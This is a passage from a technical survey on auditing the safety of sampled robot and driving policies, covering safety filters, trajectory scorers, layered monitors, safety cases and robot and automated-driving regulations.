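For some tasks, the filter requires the robot to stop before any contact. For others, it allows contact below an energy limit, such as 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move and 0.014 joules for one the robot could clamp. The policy receives images and joint positions but no speeds, so slow motion does not produce inputs unlike those it was trained on.

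Across three physical tasks near a person or an artificial face, policies succeeded 79% of the time without PACS and 80% with it. Without PACS, the robot violated the safety condition in every rollout and was in violation 56% of the time. Römer and colleagues recorded no violations with PACS. A violation meant that dangerous contact was possible, whether or not it happened.

The robot sorted blocks beside a person successfully in 80% of rollouts with PACS and 43% with a control barrier function. The barrier function pushed the arm away from the person into positions the demonstrations did not cover, and the policy struggled to recover from them.

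This seems to conflict with the AEGIS results, in which a barrier function raised success. The type of obstacle explains much of the difference. A robot that can only brake can wait for a person's hand, which soon moves away, but it would wait forever for a carton in its path. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around obstacles that stay in place to future work.

### Searching the noise for a safe action

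In *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering*, Chen and colleagues use a method called INSPO to search for noise that makes a one-step policy produce a safe chunk. It starts with 8 to 32 noise vectors and moves each one to reduce

Σ_j max(λ_j·c_j, 0) + λ_reg·(‖x‖²/N − 1)²

Each c_j is positive when the chunk breaks constraint j. The last term keeps the noise vector x, which has N entries, close to its usual length. INSPO then discards every vector whose chunk would break a constraint during the part the robot executes, and picks the remaining vector that moved least from its starting point.

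The table shows results for a camera-based Push-T policy with two obstacles added to each of 50 scenes. The score is the share of the target that the block covered, or zero if the episode broke a constraint.

| Method | Episodes with a violation | Score | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step policy alone | 84% | 12.6 | 0.01 s |
| Best of 32 draws | 78% | 18.0 | 0.01 s |
| Projecting the finished chunk | 24% | 52.9 | 0.01 s |
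| Guidance, 10-step diffusion policy | 6% | 63.6 | 0.09 s |
| INSPO, 16 noise vectors | 0% | 70.2 | 0.03 s |

With no violations in 50 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%. In the test, INSPO also had the exact positions of the obstacles, which a real robot would have to estimate. On a physical arm, INSPO completed eight of ten trials and collided in the other two, while best-of-32 selection completed four and collided in six.

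INSPO can only find actions that the policy can produce. If none of them is safe, the search fails, and Chen and colleagues say the robot then needs a separate fail-safe.

### What LRT-Diffusion's gate controls

Some methods come with a guarantee that can be mistaken for a safety guarantee. *LRT-Diffusion* (Sun and Cheng, 2026) trains a network with two outputs. The "background" output learns from all the recorded actions, and the "good" output learns from the 20% with the highest estimated advantage. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the average action in the same state.

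At each denoising step, the two outputs predict different averages for the next noisy action, μ_u for background and μ_c for good. The sampler keeps a running total of the evidence for the good output:

ℓ = Σ_t (‖a_(t−1) − μ_u‖² − ‖a_(t−1) − μ_c‖²) / (2σ_t²)

Here a_(t−1) is the noisy action drawn, and σ_t² is the variance of the noise. A gate moves the next action from the background prediction towards the good one as ℓ approaches and passes a threshold τ.

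To set the threshold, Sun and Cheng run the sampler thousands of times on the assumption that the background output is correct. They choose τ so that ℓ exceeds it in only a chosen share of runs, such as 1%. With n runs, the true rate of these false activations is, with 95% confidence, at most

1% + √(ln(40)/(2n))

For 5,000 runs, the second term is 1.9 percentage points, so a target of 1% guarantees a rate of at most 2.9%.

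This controls how often the sampler moves towards the good output without enough evidence, but not how often the robot hurts someone. If the background output produces a dangerous action in 2% of draws, a gate that never opens leaves that rate at 2%. The good output may produce dangerous actions even more often, because an action that saves time by passing close to a person can have a high advantage.

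The gate often kept actions closer to the recorded data than ordinary guidance did. On one simulated hopping task, 1.84% of actions with the gate were unlike those recorded in similar states, compared with 6.32% with guidance, though guidance earned a higher return. On one walking task, the gate produced more such actions than guidance and earned a lower return.

### Hazards that are hard to write as constraints

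A distance limit is easy to write as a formula. A constraint against spilling is much harder to write, because spilling depends on how the contents of a container move, which the robot's joint positions don't describe. A constraint on cutting is also hard, because it has to depend on what the blade touches, since a knife stroke that is safe for slicing bread is dangerous if a finger is in the way.

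In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give examples that depend even more on context, such as leaving a blanket on a space heater or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. They argue that nobody could list all the rules against such actions. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), researchers have used barrier functions to enforce some semantic constraints, but a person or system still has to identify which rule applies.

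Learned constraints use examples instead of formulas. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a world model, which compresses camera images into a short description z and predicts how z changes after each action. A classifier ℓ(z) learns from labeled images to return a negative number for failures such as spilled candy. The filter then needs to recognize states from which a failure is unavoidable, so it learns a value

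V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the predicted next state after action a. Suppose a robot has just yanked an open bag upwards. Nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ = 1, but every possible next action leads to a spill with V = −1. The value of the current state is therefore already −1. The filter has to step in before the yank, by switching to a learned backup policy that tries to keep V as high as possible.

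The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered imitation policy. It also let a person use a physical robot arm to pull on an open bag of candy, while correcting motions that would have spilled the candy.

The average E in the formula can hide a rare danger. If an action has a 10% chance of leading to a state with V = −1 and a 90% chance of leading to one with V = 1, the average is 0.8, which looks safe. Nakamura and colleagues note that a more cautious filter could use the worst of several predictions instead.

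They also state that the assurance covers only the data used to train the world model and the classifier. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) found that such filters can overestimate safety in unfamiliar situations and fail to prevent even failures they have learned about. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a world model can predict its own next compressed description well while discarding information needed for safety. One remedy is to include safety labels when training the world model, and another is to train a separate network on those labels alone.

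A household robot would need many learned constraints. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the operator specify a new one at run time. The filter then avoids states whose descriptions exceed a calibrated threshold of similarity to the specified failure. No filter can avoid a hazard that the robot's sensors don't detect. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that serves spoiled milk because it can't smell the milk.

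### How guarantees fail

Every guarantee in this section has the form "if these assumptions hold, the robot stays safe", so an auditor has to test the assumptions as well as the robot's behavior.

AEGIS can fail when its perception is wrong. Its theorem rules out collisions between the gripper and the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. Yet 31.1% of episodes with full control had a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute these mostly to choosing the wrong obstacle, locating it inaccurately or underestimating its size. To remove stray measurements, the program discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's center, which could include a handle or a blade. The theorem also doesn't cover the rest of the arm, which sometimes hit things. The auditor can compare the filter's estimate of each obstacle's position and shape with the true values, including when the obstacle is partly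 hidden.

The filter's model of the robot can be wrong too. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 5 cm to stop. If a heavy load halves its braking, it needs 10 cm, and a 7 cm margin is no longer enough. Delays cause similar errors. In the barrier example, an arm that keeps moving at 0.5 m/s for 0.6 seconds before the next check would travel the full 30 cm to the hand. The auditor should therefore test with the heaviest load, the highest speed and the longest delay that the operator allows.

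Sometimes no safe action exists, for example when two people approach from opposite sides or a hand moves towards the arm faster than the arm can retreat. The optimization then has no solution, and the software might stop the robot, repeat the last command or let the unfiltered action through. A solution can also arrive too late. When Chen and colleagues projected finished action chunks for a VLA, each decision took 2.2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4 seconds. The auditor has to create both situations and record what the robot does.

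Even a correct intervention can cause problems later in a rollout. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS lift the arm over an obstacle to heights rare in the VLA's training data, after which the policy sometimes behaved erratically. The filter still limits the collisions it was designed to prevent, but the erratic motion may create a hazard it doesn't cover, such as dropping an object. The auditor should follow each rollout with an intervention to its end and compare the outcomes with those of rollouts that didn't need one.

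The auditor can also test a filter without the policy. If the guarantee is supposed to hold whatever the policy samples, the auditor can send the filter dangerous action chunks, including ones aimed at a dummy hand. This takes far fewer trials than waiting for the policy to produce a rare unsafe action. The results should include how often the filter stops the robot or changes a harmless action, because a filter that never lets the robot move would pass every collision test.

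## Auditing a driving planner that proposes several trajectories

Most of the robot policies in earlier sections draw one action chunk and execute it, but driving planners often generate several trajectories and use a second network, the scorer, to choose one. A dangerous proposal does harm only if the scorer picks it, and in that case it doesn't help that most of the other proposals were safe. The generator and the scorer therefore need separate tests.

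### One planning cycle

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Drive*, describe a planner that works as follows:

1. A perception network turns camera images, lidar measurements and the car's own motion into a description of the scene.
2. A diffusion model generates 64 trajectories, each a list of future positions and headings.
3. The scorer rates every trajectory, and the planner picks the one with the highest score.

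A controller then converts the chosen trajectory into steering and acceleration, and the cycle starts again with new sensor data.

*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) introduced Diffusion Planner, which generates the car's trajectory together with predictions for the vehicles around it. In *RAPiD* (2026), Reddy, Barua and colleagues distilled it into a two-step model and added a scorer. They tested the result on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded human driving, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. The planner scored 79.20 out of 100 with a single draw and 79.15 with a random choice among 32 draws. When the scorer chose among the 32, the score rose to 82.13, so the whole gain came from the scorer. Using more than 32 draws didn't improve the score further, which Reddy and colleagues consider consistent with the scorer overrating some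 trajectories.

### Anchors and the quality of the other proposals

Ordinary diffusion planners often collapse to a single maneuver. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionDriveV2*, explain how an earlier planner, DiffusionDrive, avoids this. Its developers grouped human trajectories into clusters and used the center of each cluster as an anchor. One anchor may represent a left turn and another driving straight on. The sampler starts from every anchor with a limited amount of noise added, instead of from pure noise:

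τ_t^k = √ᾱ_t · a^k + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here a^k is anchor k, ε is Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t falls as the noise level t rises. DiffusionDrive uses only the low-noise part of the schedule, so each starting point stays near its anchor, and two denoising steps are enough.

The obstacle example shows why this keeps maneuvers distinct. A draw from the anchor +1 at noise level 0.4 starts at 0.6 + 0.4w, where w is Gaussian noise. This value is positive 93% of the time, so the robot nearly always passes on the +1 side. A second draw, from the anchor −1, nearly always leads it to pass on the other side.

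Each recorded scene contains only one human trajectory, so the training program finds the nearest anchor and teaches the network to turn that anchor into the human's path. For the other anchors, the network learns only to predict a low selection score, and training doesn't penalize it for turning them into trajectories that collide. Zou and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma between diversity and consistent quality.

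They measured both on NAVSIM, a benchmark that replays recorded traffic, so other vehicles don't react to the car. Its Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) is

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether a trajectory avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays in the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision, C its comfort and EP its progress. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and papers usually multiply the results by 100. A trajectory that gets zero for NC or DAC gets zero overall.

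The table shows results for 20 trajectories per scene, before any scorer chooses between them. Diversity measures the distance between trajectories relative to their length.

| Planner | Diversity | PDMS, best trajectory | PDMS, best 5 | PDMS, best 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion | 0.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 42.3 | 93.5 | 84.3 | 75.3 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 30.3 | 94.9 | 91.1 | 84.4 |

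DiffusionDriveV2 improves the weaker proposals by reinforcement learning. For each anchor, the training program generates several variations and rewards those that do better than their average. It doesn't compare a left turn with driving straight, because that could eliminate the less common maneuver. But if all variations of an anchor collide, this method would still reward the least bad ones, so the program gives every collision a fixed penalty of −1 and sets all other negative values to zero.

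With its scorer, DiffusionDriveV2 reached 91.2 on NAVSIM, compared with 88.1 for DiffusionDrive. It scored 85.5 on the benchmark's second version, which adds checks such as obeying traffic lights and keeping to the lane. Zou and colleagues warn that scorers are usually smaller than generators and may fail in unfamiliar scenes, especially when they have to reject many bad trajectories. The table can't show how serious this is, because it leaves out each scene's ten worst proposals, which a failing scorer might choose.

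A fixed set of anchors can also lack the maneuver a scene requires. *MeanFuser* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows such scenes and replaces the anchors with a continuous mixture of noise distributions. If none of the proposals is good enough, a final module can construct a new trajectory, so an auditor of such a planner has to test that final output. *MOJITO* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary noise without anchors and reaches 88.9 on NAVSIM, so a planner doesn't need anchors to score well.

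### Choosing between similar trajectories

Two nearly identical trajectories can carry very different risks. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a scene in which moving the requested endpoint by 5 cm changed the score from 100 to 0. The size of that drop is partly due to the benchmark's pass-or-fail rules, but an auditor should still shift each chosen trajectory by the controller's usual tracking error and check whether it stays safe.

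The scorer in FIRE-Drive uses a map of risk around the car:

R(P) = λ_off · (1 − p_drv(P)) + λ_obs · p_obs(P)

At each position P, p_drv is the estimated probability that the surface is drivable, p_obs is the probability of an obstacle, and the two λ values are weights. To rate a trajectory, the scorer combines this map with features along the path and gives more weight to risky places. During training, the scorer also learns where trajectories collided or left the road.

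Xie and colleagues tested the scorer separately from the generator by training three versions of the scorer and giving them identical trajectories. The full version scored 91.0, and the version without the risk information scored 90.3. Their collision-avoidance scores were 98.4 and 98.2. The gain is modest. The map also depends on the perception network, so it will omit a motorcycle that the network misses.

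For some planners, the scorer causes most of the remaining failures. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the best of 64 proposals scored 99.75 on average, while the chosen one scored 94.76. The planner chose a zero-scoring trajectory in 1.86% of scenes. At most 0.25% of scenes could have had only zero-scoring proposals, because otherwise the average for the best proposal would have been below 99.75. So in at least 86% of the scenes where the planner chose a zero-scoring trajectory, the proposals included a better one that the scorer failed to select.

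Developers can fix this by retraining only the scorer, as *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) notes. Changing only the generator is riskier. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* compares two scorers, one trained on initial proposals and the other on refined versions of them. Each did better on the kind it was trained on, by 0.6 points for initial proposals and 1.2 for refined ones. An auditor should therefore repeat the scorer's tests whenever the generator changes.

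Adding candidates can also make the choice worse, as it did for robot arms with imperfect verifiers. *DriveTTO* added 960 trajectories to the 64 best-rated proposals of six planners. The best available score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points for every planner, but the score of the chosen trajectory fell by 1.5 to 1.9. Using two scorers together raised the chosen trajectory's score again by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

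### What an average score hides

The planner that *DriveTTO* starts from averages 94.88 on NAVSIM but scores zero in 198 of 12,146 scenes (1.63%). If it did as well in those scenes as in the others, its average would rise by only about 1.6 points. Another planner could have the same average with no zeros.

DriveTTO's search for better trajectories raised the average score to 95.51. Per run, it raised about 102 of the 198 zero-scoring scenes above zero and produced zeros in 41 others. In 118 scenes, the score fell by more than 20 points. An auditor who compares two versions of a planner should count new failures separately, because gains in other scenes can offset them in the average.

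An average score can rise while safety gets worse. During FIRE-Drive's development, extra training trajectories raised the PDMS from 89.0 to 90.3 but lowered the scores for avoiding collisions and for time to collision. The finished planner had a PDMS of 91.5 but successfully completed only 42.73% of 220 routes on Bench2Drive, where its actions affect what happens next. The two benchmarks use different simulators and tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to a single cause.

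### A worked audit of an unprotected turn

The numbers in this example are invented. A car has to turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. The auditor simulates 10,000 approaches with varied traffic, and in each one the planner proposes 20 trajectories at the stop line. Some yield and others go. A separate simulation that was not used to train the scorer labels each trajectory as safe or unsafe.

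| Measurement | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 60,000 of 200,000 (30%) |
| Approaches with no safe proposal | 10 of 10,000 (0.1%) |
| Unsafe choice although a safe proposal existed | 50 of 9,990 (0.5%) |
| Unsafe trajectory executed | 60 of 10,000 (0.6%) |

The executed risk follows from the two middle rows. If G is the probability that the generator offers nothing safe, and E is the scorer's error rate when it does, then

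executed risk = G + (1 − G) · E = 0.1% + 99.9% × 0.5% ≈ 0.6%

The 30% doesn't appear in this formula. Halving it would change nothing if the scorer already rejected the proposals this removed. A perfect scorer would prevent 50 of the 60 unsafe turns, but preventing the other 10 would require a better generator or a fallback such as braking.

The auditor then looks at where the scorer's 50 errors occurred. Suppose 40 of them fall among the 200 approaches with an oncoming motorcycle. The error rate is 20% on those approaches and about 0.1% on the rest. In a city where motorcycles appear in 10% of approaches instead of 2%, the scorer's overall error rate would be about 2.1%.

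Rerunning each of the 60 unsafe approaches with new noise shows how many were unlucky draws. If most were, some of the approaches that passed may carry a similar risk, and the auditor has to rerun a sample of those too.

Now suppose the developer compares this scorer with a more cautious one, using the approaches that have a safe proposal:

| Chosen trajectory | Current scorer | Cautious scorer |
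|---|---|---|
| Best proposal (score 100) | 95% | 90% |
| Safe but slower (score 90) | 4.5% | 10% |
| Unsafe (score 0) | 0.5% | 0% |
| Average score | 99.05 | 99.00 |

The current scorer is the only one that chooses unsafe trajectories, but it finds the best proposal more often and has the higher average. A developer who relied on either of those measures would keep it.

Accuracy can mislead in real tests too. In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), a scorer chose from 133 trajectories and picked the one closest to an expert driver's path 12.12% of the time. A variant picked the closest one 12.65% of the time, but its choices were further from the expert's path on average. Neither accuracy nor average distance measures how dangerous the worst choices were.

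### Switching between yielding and going

The table for the unprotected turn covers only the decision at the stop line. Suppose the car safely starts to turn in 4,000 of the 10,000 approaches, needs two seconds to clear the oncoming lane, and makes a new plan every half second. If each of the four plans made during the turn has a 0.5% chance of switching to yielding, the car will stop in the oncoming lane in about 79 approaches. If another vehicle is dangerously close in a quarter of those, switching adds about 20 unsafe turns to the 60 already found, which brings the total risk to 0.8%. A benchmark that scores one plan per scene can miss all 20 because it doesn't test consecutive plans.

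*Drive-JEPA* (2026) reduces switching by adjusting each trajectory's score S with a comfort term S_c, which compares it with the previously chosen trajectory:

S ← (7S + S_c) / 8

Suppose S_c is 1 for continuing to go and 0 for yielding. The planner then chooses to yield only if the original score for yielding is more than 1/7 (about 0.14) higher than the score for going. Like other remedies that favor the old plan, this could delay a necessary switch, for example when a cyclist appears before the car has entered the lane.

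Training a planner for a higher score can make its successive plans less consistent. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, additional training scenes raised a planner's overall score from 50.8 to 56.1 on a set of hard NAVSIM scenes. In the second stage of that test, the score for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3.

Reddy and colleagues show examples of Diffusion Planner hesitating at intersections and then moving abruptly. They don't trace this to the sampling noise.

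### Generating dangerous traffic

Recorded driving contains few close calls, so an audit also needs traffic that creates them. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same trained diffusion model both to plan a car's driving and to control another vehicle that endangers it.

They steer the second vehicle by guidance. To make it cut in, they penalize its squared distance from the center of the tested car's lane. To make it brake, they penalize any progress beyond a gradually slowing target. To make it collide at an intersection, they aim it at where the tested car will be a moment later, which leaves the tested car some time to react. Further penalties keep the second vehicle on the road, and it adapts its motion as the tested car responds.

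The main test compared Diffusion Planner with a version of it that uses a different network design, in 25 highway-style scenes that combined cutting in with braking.

| Planner | Score, normal traffic | Score, dangerous traffic | At-fault collisions, normal | At-fault collisions, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 80.49 | 67.29 | 4% | 23% |
| Modified version | 84.65 | 53.96 | 4% | 26% |

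The modified version did better in normal traffic but lost more than twice as many points in dangerous traffic. The collision rates don't distinguish the two planners, since a single scene is 4% of the test. In the cut-in and braking examples, both planners braked but never steered around the other vehicle. Both also did poorly at intersections, where braking alone can't always prevent a crossing collision.

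Pal and colleagues selected the scenes by hand and acknowledge that this may have introduced bias. Like other searches for failures, the test doesn't show how often such situations occur on the road. The model that generates the traffic also learned from the same kind of recordings as the planners, so it may leave out behaviors that those recordings lack.

### Nvidia's Alpamayo and evidence from the road

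Some driving models, such as Nvidia's Alpamayo, have no scorer. Alpamayo first writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), a flow-matching network then turns Gaussian noise into acceleration and curvature values, which a further step converts into a trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that this network runs five sampling steps in 8.75 milliseconds, out of 99 milliseconds for the whole model.

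Alpamayo 1 generates one trajectory by default, though users can raise the number (*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, 2026). With the default setting, no scorer can reject a bad sample. An auditor should therefore test the model the way they would test a robot policy that executes its only sample.

An auditor has to label maneuvers from the trajectories and not from the written explanation, because the explanation does not reliably show which maneuver the model has chosen. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compared the stated direction with the side on which the trajectory ended. Alpamayo-1.5 followed its stated direction in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance.

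Crash rates on public roads measure the whole car, including its perception, planner, controller, safety filters and any human help. Unsafe choices are also slow to show up in crash rates, because other drivers often brake in time. In the invented turn example, suppose one unsafe turn in 100 ends in a crash. The car would then crash once in 12,500 approaches on average. In 10,000 approaches, it would make about 80 unsafe turns but still have about a 45% chance of not crashing.

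To show that an unlucky draw caused a crash, investigators have to replay the decision from a complete log, because a crash report alone isn't enough. For these planners, a complete log includes every proposal and its score.

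## Deciding whether the evidence supports deployment

A crash record builds up only after a machine enters service, so developers write a safety case to decide whether to deploy it. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. UL 4600 is a standard for self-driving cars and other products that work without human supervision.

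Suppose someone cites 299 clean rollouts as evidence that at most 1% of rollouts are unsafe. They also have to show that the rollouts were independent, used the deployed settings and took place in scenes like those in the workplace. If the scenes were too easy, the evidence doesn't support the claim, however many rollouts there were.

Sinha and colleagues point out that testing safety in the real world is itself unsafe, so the case for deploying a general-purpose robot has to depend heavily on simulation and other offline tests. Whoever makes that case also has to show why the results carry over to the real machine.

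### The claims a sampled policy needs

A simpler alternative is a pass-or-fail gate. Kim's ROBOGATE has five thresholds, including a grasp success rate of at least 92%, at most 3% of objects dropped, and no collisions. But "no collisions" means little without the number of runs. A policy that collides in 1% of runs has about a 50% chance of completing 68 runs without a collision.

A safety case for a sampled policy needs at least four claims:

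| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine works only in conditions the tests covered | A written list of conditions, and tests of what happens when the machine leaves them | Logged scenes that match nothing on the list |
| Unsafe draws stay below a stated rate | Independent trials with the deployed settings | A danger that the definition of "unsafe" left out |
| Monitors and constraints stop a stated share of unsafe actions | Tests on known unsafe actions | Cases that every layer misses |
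| The machine can always reach a safe state | Alarms triggered at many different moments | A situation in which stopping causes harm |

For cars, the operating conditions include road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. For a robot, they might include the objects it handles, its heaviest load and where people may stand.

The stated rate should be based on the harm it allows, because a percentage can sound safer than it is. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) note in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Sinha and colleagues recommend grading failures by severity, so a case could allow a robot to drop some sponges but almost never to hit a person.

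China's new standard for automated driving sets out a specific fallback. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the standard covers cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. If the person doesn't respond, the car must try to stop safely at the roadside without obstructing traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must at least stop within its lane. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027.

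### When two layers miss the same cases

Suppose one draw in 1,000 is unsafe, and the robot has a monitor and a safety filter that each miss 10% of unsafe actions. The rate that gets past both is

P = b · m · f

where b is the base rate, m is the share of unsafe actions that the monitor misses, and f is the share of those missed actions that the filter also misses. If the misses are independent, f is 10% and P is 1 in 100,000. If the two layers miss exactly the same cases, f is 100% and P is 1 in 10,000, so the second layer adds nothing.

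Many real systems will fall somewhere in between. Suppose a person's hand is hidden from the camera in 5% of unsafe cases, both layers always miss those cases, and their other misses are independent. Each layer still misses 10% of unsafe cases overall, but f rises to 53%.

| Misses | f | Unsafe actions that get through | Average interval at 7,200 draws an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 14 hours |
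| Partly shared | 53% | 1 in 19,000 | 2.6 hours |
| Identical | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 hours |

None of these rates would be acceptable if the action could seriously injure someone. To let through only one unsafe action in 10,000 hours, the policy would need a base rate of 1 in 720,000 with independent layers, or 1 in 7.2 million with identical ones. Showing the first rate would take about 2.2 million independent clean trials, and showing the second would take about 22 million.

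An alarm that comes too late also counts as a miss. If the monitor detects 90% of unsafe actions, but the robot fails to reach a safe state in time after 5% of those alarms, the monitor's real miss rate is 14.5%.

### How to test for shared misses

The auditor uses the rare-event and search methods described earlier to collect unsafe actions from many scenes, then tests the monitor and the filter on each action with the other layer turned off. Otherwise, an early stop by the monitor would hide what the filter would have done.

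If two layers each miss 100 of the same 1,000 unsafe actions, and their misses are independent, about ten actions should get past both. If 50 did, that would be strong evidence that the layers share a weakness.

The safety case can use the number of cases that both layers miss, without assuming that the layers fail independently. If both miss ten of 1,000 independent unsafe cases, the 95% upper limit on the share they both miss is 1.7%. If 1 in 1,000 draws is unsafe, then at most about 1 in 59,000 draws would be unsafe and get through. This holds only if the collection contains each kind of danger about as often as the robot meets it. A search usually finds some kinds too often, so the auditor has to weight the results to correct for this.

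Shared causes of failure may be too rare to appear in such a collection, so the auditor should also create them. Covering a camera, dimming the lights or slowing the processor shows whether one fault disables both layers. If it does, adding a third layer helps only when that layer still works under the same fault. A force limit in the motor controller, for example, works without a camera.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides a template argument for a safety monitor that works alongside a machine-learning component. An auditor who uses the template for a sampled policy should add the joint count as evidence.

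### Changes that reopen the case

Each claim should list the settings on which its evidence depends, so that a change shows which claims need new tests.

| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Another training run may keep a different mode | All tests that involve the policy |
| New sampler or step count | The mix of behaviors can change even if success doesn't | Mode counts, unsafe rate, monitor thresholds and timing |
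| New noise rule | Old limits describe a different set of draws | Unsafe rate in varied scenes, and monitor thresholds |
| New verifier | It may prefer a dangerous candidate that the old one rejected | Selected actions and shared misses |
| New workplace | People, objects and lighting differ | Operating conditions, unsafe rate, shared misses and fallback |

A new processor or software library may need less work. The developer can replay several thousand logged draws and compare the commands. If they all match and the timing hasn't changed, most of the case still holds.

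Regulators are still working out how to treat updates. A UN working paper summarized by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained model as a new version of the system, which must be validated and assessed again. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through the developer's internal processes, partly to avoid approving model updates again, according to another GlobalAutoRegs summary. The two approaches are compatible if the developer repeats the tests but doesn't need a new approval. For a policy that samples its actions, the developer's tests would then have to include mode counts.

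Evidence from operation can also give reason to reconsider deployment before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested warning metrics on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a crash as more dangerous than normal driving about 88% of the time, and time to collision did so about 83% of the time.

### Rules for robots and other machines

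Part 1 of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, treats the robot as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 covers the finished application or robot cell. ISO (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can access, so the standard does not cover a household humanoid. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that the standard's safety principles can still be useful for such robots.

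The standard requires inherently safe design, protective measures and information for users. Kim writes that it gives limited guidance on validating learned policies. An integrator can partly avoid this gap by relying on fences, speed limits and force limits that work whatever action the policy samples. The case for deployment is much harder to make if safety depends on the policy rarely choosing a bad action.

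The EU Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, according to BAuA's *The new European Machinery Regulation*. Its high-risk list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation* explains that an independent body must assess machines in which AI performs a safety function.

But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* takes the term to cover AI-based safety systems, while Baker McKenzie lists such components among "AI-related machinery". Intertek (2025) asks whether it covers only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also models that finish learning before deployment.

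Under the narrower reading, random sampling alone shouldn't put a policy with frozen weights on the list, because its actions vary but the policy doesn't evolve. Under the broader reading, a learned monitor that protects people would probably need independent assessment. The policy itself might too, if the safety case relies on its low rate of unsafe sampled actions to protect people.

The regulation also defines "substantial modification", and Baker McKenzie says that those who modify machinery will need to assess the risk. New weights or a new sampler could raise the question of whether a machine has been substantially modified, even if its hardware stays the same.

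### Rules for automated driving

UL 4600, whose third edition appeared on March 17, 2023, covers the validation of machine learning, but UL states that it sets no pass-or-fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. Two developers could both follow it while arguing that very different rates of unsafe sampled actions are acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in safety-related systems in road vehicles. According to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, its topics include how to show that the software tools used to develop a model are trustworthy. For a sampled planner, an auditor should also check that the sampler and random number generator are trustworthy, since either can change the chosen trajectory even if the weights stay the same.

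These documents supplement older car standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that standards for hardware faults, software faults and functional shortcomings are not enough for highly automated cars, and identifies the probabilistic behavior of AI as one difficulty.

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for a regulation on automated driving, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. Under the United Nations (2026) notice of July 30, it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object by the end of January 2027. A parallel text for countries such as the United States and China is a non-binding template.

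According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They need a safety case, a safety management system and a way to monitor cars in service. UN News (2026) adds that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the January draft of the template, which shares its technical basis with the regulation. The draft states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no quantitative performance requirements. No finite number of tests can prove that a sampled planner will never cause a collision, so the draft lets the manufacturer argue that the remaining risk is not "unreasonable". The manufacturer therefore has to propose an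 acceptable rate of unsafe draws and the number of times to repeat each scene, and the assessor has to decide whether they are good enough.

### Whether a certified policy should be deterministic

To make a policy fully deterministic, a developer has to combine a deterministic sampler with a constant noise vector.

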